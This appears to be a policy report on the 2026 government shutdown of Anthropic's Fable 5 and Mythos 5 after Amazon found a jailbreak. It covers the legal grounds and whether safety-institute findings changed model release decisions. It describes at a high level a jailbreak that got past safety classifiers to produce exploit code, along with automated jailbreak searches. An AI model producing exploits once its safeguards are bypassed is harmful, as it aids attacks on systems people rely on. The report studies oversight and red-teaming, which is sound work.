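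Accounts differ on whether the government accepted the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials several times about the planned 9 June release and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another told Reuters that the government had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an official claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay its new models and the company had declined, according to the legal site Lawfare.

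Several agencies were dealing with Anthropic, so different officials may have told it different things. Because the arrangement was voluntary, no official had to write down a decision, and outsiders can't check who is right. If the official's version is correct, the developer refused to delay, which would be much more important than the argument about the jailbreak.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

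Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed its models to be used for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

A dispute over Project Glasswing made things worse. That spring the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's side says it cut the company off quickly when asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

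Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

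Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the warning may have been less accidental than that version makes it sound. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning.

According to an Anthropic source, the company received a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched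 them off for everyone.

The shutdown hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. The NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos and was affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Other Anthropic models stayed online, so most customers could switch to a weaker one.

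### Two accounts of the refusal

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X the next day. His account, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes in detail, differs from Anthropic's on nearly every important point.

| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
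|---|---|---|
| Severity of the jailbreak | Serious, because it made a cyber-weapon usable | Narrow, exposing a few minor flaws that other public models could find |
| The government's request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, after hours of talks | Take both models down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| Anthropic's answer | Amodei refused to do either | Executives explained why the report showed no failure of Fable 5's safety systems, then obeyed the letter |
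| Reason for the order | A reluctant last resort, unrelated to earlier disputes | A misunderstanding |

The public evidence on severity mostly favours Anthropic. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

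Anthropic chose these tests and had a large financial stake in the results. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

*Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours That Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, so officials may have known something they could not disclose. But it is hard to give their claim about a cyber-weapon much weight because the government has not published its own analysis.

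A weakness in Anthropic's position is that its safeguards let through something of a kind they were supposed to stop. In a later post on what Fable 5's classifiers are for, Anthropic lists writing exploits among the high-risk activities it tries to block, and Amazon's researchers got the model to write one. Anthropic calls the case borderline and the work routine, and the result may well have been harmless, but an official could reasonably worry that the same technique might produce a worse exploit with more effort. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked nothing that only a Mythos-level model could do.

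The charge that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak is harder to judge. Anthropic needs days, not 90 minutes, to adjust a classifier, so by Friday afternoon it could follow an instruction to fix the model or withdraw it only by withdrawing it. Anthropic does not deny that it kept Fable 5 running until the letter came.

The government might have accepted less than an immediate fix. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" rather than dismissing the problem as isolated. Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a similar complaint from a senior official about the company's "recklessness". If Anthropic spent those hours arguing that no fix was needed, it probably misjudged the officials. But how a company behaves on the phone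 is a poor reason to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Other possible motives

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, said officials feared that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

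This would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations that already had most of the cyber safeguards removed, so they had little use for a jailbreak of Fable 5. But if a Chinese group had got into Mythos, Anthropic's eventual fix, a better classifier on Fable 5, would not keep it out. The fix fits the complaint about the jailbreak much better than the reason in the letter.

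Many people suspected that the order was revenge. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to the company raised "serious questions" about its motives. But an official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

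That distinction would make sense if Amazon's technique had unlocked Mythos-level abilities. If it only unlocked what GPT-5.5 would do anyway, the government had as much reason to act against GPT-5.5. But an administration that only wanted to punish Anthropic would probably not have dropped the controls within three weeks.

### The legal grounds

The order was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to publish it or ask for comments first. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign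 national.

Lutnick claimed two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
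- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground is an odd basis for a worldwide rule, because such a rule also covers people with no link to Russian intelligence. The first raises the question of whether Lutnick followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked him this on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it.

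Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He said "is informed" letters do not need the same sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments as licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

The bigger dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This could plainly cover a French engineer at Anthropic who works with a model's weights. But a customer only types questions and gets answers, while the weights stay on the server.

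Commerce had itself treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce did not yet have this power.

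The government could argue that access to a model lets a rival copy it through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of doing this, so it could not easily deny the risk. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

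Rozenshtein also suggests that the model's answers could be the controlled technology. Instructions for breaking into a power station, for example, might count as information needed to use a controlled cyber tool. This argument seems more promising, because a user certainly receives the answer. But it would support a control on dangerous answers much better than a ban that also covers harmless requests from foreigners, such as help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

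Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on national security, so the government might have won anyway, though probably not on the whole order.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

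No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported its argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

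Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next developer may not want to fight it in court either. Anthropic had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted those plans. A company in that position benefits far more from reaching a deal in three weeks than from winning in court after a year.

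### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, reportedly because officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those, so the government had to either accept weaker safeguards or keep the models offline indefinitely.

Lutnick's Commerce Department led the technical discussions. The NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and a Treasury official also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source thought this was far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally need.

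On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of about 100 American organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which was reasonable because the government knew who would be using it.

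Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after about 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that if a request does get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need.

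The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block more harmless requests than any earlier model's, and many users had complained. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, programmers are now getting more false alarms for very little gain in safety. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

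CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That statement, from the company CAISI was testing, is the only public account of the test. Anthropic gave no success rates and did not say how long the researchers had or whether they tried variations on Amazon's technique.

Taken at face value, the sentence is awkward for the Commerce Department, because it suggests that the government's own experts at CAISI thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong and had a much better opinion of Fable 5 than the officials who shut it down. But strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness, and CAISI might have stated its view more cautiously itself.

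The test probably helped get the controls lifted, since CAISI belongs to the department that was running the talks, but how much it helped is unclear. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, and referred to the risk of diversion rather than the strength of the safeguards.

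Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with them. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Lutnick wrote in his letter that the company had also agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to DW and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

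Anthropic was already doing some of this. None of the published promises requires the company to hold back a model that government testers consider dangerous, so CAISI gained better access from the dispute but no new authority. Lutnick nevertheless wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That wording describes a licensing system, but the executive order he was working under had set up only voluntary testing.

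### A block from outside the institutes

The American government shut down the model about a day after hearing of a weakness. If Amazon had found a way for strangers to attack hospitals, that speed would have been very valuable, and few of the proposed licensing laws would work as fast. In practice, then, Washington can stop a dangerous model, although some people say it has no means of doing so and a court might one day agree with them.

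But export control is poorly suited to this purpose. The letter stopped Fable 5 completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept selling to Americans, including any American criminal who knew the jailbreak. The letter also affected the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5, although nobody had publicly accused most of them of anything. A law written for this purpose could have let the government suspend only Fable 5, or only its help with cybersecurity.

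The decisive finding also came from outside the institutes. AISI and the US government had spent weeks attacking Fable 5, but this seems not to have protected Anthropic once Amazon's chief executive spoke to the treasury secretary. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the part of the department responsible for assessments. He may have meant its testing before the launch. CAISI would have had less than a day to examine Amazon's technique before officials issued their ultimatum.

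It is too early to know how the order will affect what developers show to testers. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic promised more access, but it did so while its best models were offline. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. A developer that shares its models after hearing that may be acting partly out of fear, so its cooperation is weaker evidence that agreements work without compulsion.

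The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have fixed the jailbreak without an order. The company had acted on many of the institutes' findings in 2025, and Amazon had told it about this weakness before the government got involved. But on 12 June Anthropic argued that the weakness hardly mattered. It might have left the jailbreak unfixed, or dealt with it in a routine update that caused fewer false alarms.

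Anthropic's statement that evening repeated Amodei's call from days earlier for a lawful power to block unsafe models, so the company already held this position before the order. Under such a process, CAISI could have spent the weekend testing whether Amazon's technique got anything out of Fable 5 that GPT-5.5 would not have given to anyone who asked. If Anthropic's later results are right, CAISI would have found that it did not, and the government could have asked for a patch while the model stayed on sale.

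## Whether findings have changed release decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed many of the weaknesses that AISI and CAISI found in 2025, but a developer gives up much more by postponing a launch or keeping a model from most of its customers than by fixing weaknesses. Both companies held models back in 2026, but an institute's finding is not clearly the reason in any public case. The company's own tests or a request from the White House usually explain the decision better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes closest to an exception, but CAISI may have done more to get that model released than to hold it back.

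### Four tests of influence

A model's release terms are when it comes out, who can use it and which safeguards it has. A finding by AISI or CAISI changed those terms only if:

- the institute reported it before the developer settled the terms;
- the people who made the decision knew about it;
- the terms changed; and
- they would not have changed anyway.

The jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5 in 2025 passes the first two tests, since OpenAI described it on launch day. It fails the third because OpenAI launched the model without waiting for the patch. If the same customers get a model on the same day, it makes more sense to call a patch before launch a repair than a change to the release terms, even though it slightly alters the safeguards.

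The fourth test is the hardest to apply. Suppose AISI warns a company on Monday that its new model can break into banks, and the company postpones the launch on Wednesday. AISI would appear to have influenced the decision even if the managers had already decided to wait after the company's own engineers reported the danger a week earlier.

A reassuring finding can also change a release decision. If officials delay a model until CAISI has examined it, and CAISI finds nothing alarming, the finding has affected the release date.

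### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom the company pays to stress-test its models, tried it and was staggered by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public and would let only Project Glasswing partners use it, solely for cybersecurity.

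In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it chose a small group of partners "based on these findings", to give priority to defence. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

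Limiting access to a short list of users took the place of some other safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners' requests but did not block them, so that defenders could get on with their work. For publicly available models, Anthropic planned to block the most dangerous requests.

The AI Security Institute also tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The hardest exercise with a full result was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, and neither simulation had defenders who fought back.

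AISI's results were serious, but AISI gave no date for its tests, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had the results when it made its decision. Anthropic wrote that "government organizations" were among the outside groups that received the model, and that it took their results into account in its overall risk assessment. The people who made the decision therefore probably knew of some government findings.

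The system card also summarises tests that an outside group ran on an early version of the model. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network but could not complete one on industrial equipment. These tests sound much like AISI's, but another group may have run them. Anthropic did not name the tester, and it said the network attack would take an expert "over 10 hours", while AISI estimates 20 hours for its own exercise.

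Even an early result might have come too late to affect the release decision. According to a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, Anthropic gave its launch partners access weeks before the April announcement. By then it had evidently decided who would get the model first, though it may still have been considering whether to sell it to everyone a month or two later.

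The fourth test gives the strongest reason to doubt that AISI influenced the decision, because Anthropic's own findings were more alarming. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic had already seen the model break software that billions of people use. AISI's milder finding seems unlikely to have changed the decision, unless Anthropic's managers distrusted their own staff and wanted outside confirmation.

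AISI's figures gave people outside Anthropic independent evidence that the model was unusually capable. This was useful because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Schneier on Security complained that the public had "remarkably little" with which to evaluate Anthropic's decision.

Another part of the government, the White House, did try to change who could use Mythos Preview. That spring it told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power for so many users. "Compute is not a constraint," the company replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection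 did not prevent expansion for long. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently expanded the programme to partners in industry and other countries.

CAISI does not test whether a company has enough computing power, so that objection did not come from its findings. The security concern could have come from its work, but it could just as easily have come from Anthropic's announcement.

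### GPT-5.6

The White House had more success with OpenAI. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when, on 24 June, Sam Altman told his staff that it would start with a limited preview because the federal government had asked for one, The Information reported.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science policy office, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. However, an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to delay Fable 5. If that is true, the OpenAI request was not the first.

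Officials seem to have acted because of GPT-5.6's general capabilities rather than a particular flaw. A source told Quartz (2026) that the government stepped in because the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos 5, which was offline at the time. CAISI may have supplied that comparison. But OpenAI also considered the models similar and had been briefing officials for weeks, so officials would probably have known without CAISI.

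The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved them, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because a company that shares a list without needing approval can still ignore the government's response.

OpenAI also said that the government supported a wider launch soon if further testing raised no concerns. For the next two weeks, CAISI could not forbid the launch, but its findings could have delayed it. A bad result would have given the White House a reason to ask for more time, and OpenAI had already agreed to one such request.

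CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The White House objected to that phrase, and an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

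Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and that he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Quartz (2026) reported that, by his account, federal reviewers flagged concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

This is the best public evidence that an institute's finding changed a release. CAISI tested the model before its general launch, and OpenAI's staff almost certainly knew the results, since they had travelled to Washington to discuss them. If CAISI found a flaw in the safeguards and OpenAI withheld the model from the public until it had fixed the flaw, the finding passes the third test and perhaps the fourth.

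But Altman did not say what the changes were, as Fortune (2026) noted. They might have been new classifiers, or small adjustments that would have gone into the next update anyway. He said he dealt with the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, so some of the concerns may have come from them. He also had good reason to praise the government, which had forced his main rival's best models offline a month earlier.

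OpenAI's own testing could also explain some of the changes. OpenAI reported that it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it kept testing during the preview. If its system and CAISI's researchers found the same weakness in the same week, even OpenAI's engineers might struggle to tell which report led to the fix.

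The launch date is weak evidence of whether CAISI's findings affected the release decision. OpenAI had said on 26 June that it expected to release the model widely "in the coming weeks", and it did so 13 days later, so CAISI's tests apparently did not delay it much. A worse result might have delayed it, and a good one probably made officials more comfortable with the launch, as CAISI's test of Anthropic's repaired classifier may have done for Fable 5.

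It is less clear whether AISI's findings affected the release of GPT-5.6. Callahan (2026) wrote in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that AISI found universal jailbreaks in the model and that OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI patched those jailbreaks before release, the case resembles its work with AISI on ChatGPT Agent; if not, it resembles the release of GPT-5, though GPT-5.6 is a more dangerous model.

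The White House request, by contrast, clearly meets all four tests. It came before the launch, and Altman knew about it. The release terms changed, and OpenAI made clear it would have preferred to release the model differently. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The company also wrote that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

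### Who chooses the partners

In July the White House seems to have extended its influence from one launch to the choice of trusted partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a CNBC report of 17 July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen for themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. According to Quartz (2026), a new government programme, Gold Eagle, would act as a clearinghouse with authority to decide which partners got access.

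The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Nine days earlier it had denied that it approves releases. These statements and CNBC's report could all be true, because approving a list of partners is different from approving a public launch. But when a model goes only to partners, as Mythos Preview did, whoever chooses the partners decides the most important part of its release terms, and a government could block the model by removing every name from the list.

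Institute findings probably matter less in deciding who gets access to a model than in deciding whether to launch it. Whether a telecoms company should get a model that can break into networks depends partly on what the model can do, which CAISI can measure. It depends more on who owns the company, how well it protects its accounts and whether its software runs anything important. Intelligence agencies know more about those questions than AI testers do. For example, the South Korean company worried officials in the spring because of its suspected links to China.

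### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI slowed the release of its next major model, Astra, because of its own tests. On 7 August, the company announced that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

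More testing confirmed the suspicion, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed Astra at the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

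OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning. Businesses got access first, to give them time to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

The UK and US governments had both looked at the model by then. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI tested it before the public release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Either review might have affected the final safeguards or the choice to begin with businesses. But when OpenAI slowed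 the release in August, it cited its internal evaluations, so there is little reason to think an institute caused the delay.

Later in September, OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

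OpenAI postponed this model during a close race with Anthropic, which is strong evidence that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes delay a release without being forced to. But OpenAI acted on its own tests, and a company may trust its own engineers more than it trusts government testers.

The Astra models also suggest why institutes so rarely pass the fourth test. OpenAI and Anthropic have their models months before anyone else does and have far more computing power for testing them, so a careful developer will usually discover a dangerous capability first. AISI could do its job perfectly and still have almost no effect on the release terms, because the developer would already have changed them. An institute's finding should matter most at a company that has not looked hard enough, or has found a danger and not acted on it. None of the models here came from such a company, so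 these cases provide little evidence of what would happen there.

### The results side by side

| Decision in 2026 | Finding came first? | Deciders knew? | Terms changed? | Finding made the difference? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview goes only to partners (April) | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Anthropic's own tests |
| GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies (June) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably not | White House request |
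| GPT-5.6 goes to the public (July) | Yes | Almost certainly | Wider access; safeguards perhaps | Possibly | OpenAI's plans, with some influence from CAISI |
| White House starts choosing partners (July) | No known finding | Not applicable | Yes | No sign of it | White House policy |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra (August) | No known finding | Not applicable | Yes | Probably not | OpenAI's own tests |
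| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No known finding | Not applicable | Yes | No sign of it | OpenAI's own tests |

The last column is less certain than it looks, because one of the three sources of change can obscure another. A White House request may be based on a classified result from CAISI, a briefing by the developer, or a phone call from a competitor. The government has not published its review framework, so outsiders also can't tell whether a test result crossed the framework's threshold.

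An institute's work can also shape a company's own tests. AISI had spent more than a year showing OpenAI how to attack OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's automated search for jailbreaks may have used what its engineers learned. If so, AISI influenced GPT-5.6 before it saw the model. Such influence could matter more than any single report, but the table would not show it.

The public cases may be unrepresentative too. If AISI persuaded a company to delay an unannounced model, outsiders would never learn of the delay. Some such delays may well have happened. But the companies like to publicise their work with the institutes, and AISI likes to publicise the vulnerabilities it finds. If institutes had often delayed launches, somebody would probably have hinted at it by now.

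### What the companies' own rules require

A developer could remove some of this doubt by promising to wait for an institute's findings, respond to them or publish them. Anthropic makes no such promise in the Mythos Preview system card's description of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The description covers the policy's third version, which the company adopted in February 2026.

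Anthropic's experts first gather evidence from automated tests, trials with human volunteers and assessments by outsiders. AISI's results can be part of this evidence. The experts write up their findings and ask colleagues for comments. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the new model affects the company's overall estimate of risk. Nothing in the account requires the officer to wait for AISI's results or to explain a disagreement with them.

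Anthropic stated in a footnote that its policy's requirements were not the reason it kept Mythos Preview from the public, which was the most important release decision of the spring. The company deserves credit for being more cautious than its rules required, but it could be less cautious next time without breaking them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had more effect on Astra, because it requires stronger safeguards for models at the Critical level during development and before release. OpenAI determines when a model has reached that level, and it relied on its own evaluations to decide. If CAISI thought a model was Critical and OpenAI thought it fell just short, the framework would require those safeguards only if CAISI could change OpenAI's mind.

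OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 came closest to a promise to wait, because the wider launch depended on the government having no concerns after further tests. The arrangement applied to one model, and OpenAI said it did not want the process to become normal.

The companies also differ in what they publish. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on CAISI's and AISI's cyber evaluations, so readers could at least see who had done the testing. Anthropic's summary of the outside cyber tests of Mythos Preview runs to more than a page but doesn't name the tester. Either company could reverse its choice with its next model.

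If a developer promises to wait for AISI's report before releasing a model, the promise should define release as giving access to any outside user. The forum post about Mythos Preview argues that Anthropic broke its own policy, which requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a much more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but its launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. The dispute is about whether giving a model to large companies counts as deploying it publicly. A developer that promised to wait for AISI before "release" could exploit the same ambiguity by giving the model to dozens of companies before AISI reported.

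Developers could also make the fourth test much easier to apply by writing down their plans before the testers report. Suppose a company records on 1 May that it intends to sell a model to everyone on 1 June, but the model goes to 20 partners on 1 July instead. If the company also kept a dated list of requests from officials and of serious findings, both its own and the institutes', an auditor could work out what changed the plan. OpenAI did a small part of this in June, when it said publicly that it would have preferred a broad launch, which is why the White House's influence on GPT-5.6 is much easier to establish than CAISI's.

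## Access and publication when testing depends on consent

AISI missed the chance to test several leading American models before their release in September 2026, and CAISI had stopped publishing most of its evaluations in June. Neither institute has a legal right to see a model early, so AISI could do little but wait until the White House dropped its objection, reportedly in October.

### Mythos 5.1

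Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to include more partners. Anthropic did not explain why AISI was not included.

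The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wanted testing to be compulsory. It also quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If so, testing only in America would mean less testing overall.

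Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected this to continue. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might therefore see a British institute's pre-release testing of American models as a foreign government trying to regulate them. He thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious".

But one withheld model was weak evidence for this, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next big release to see whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

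### The White House request

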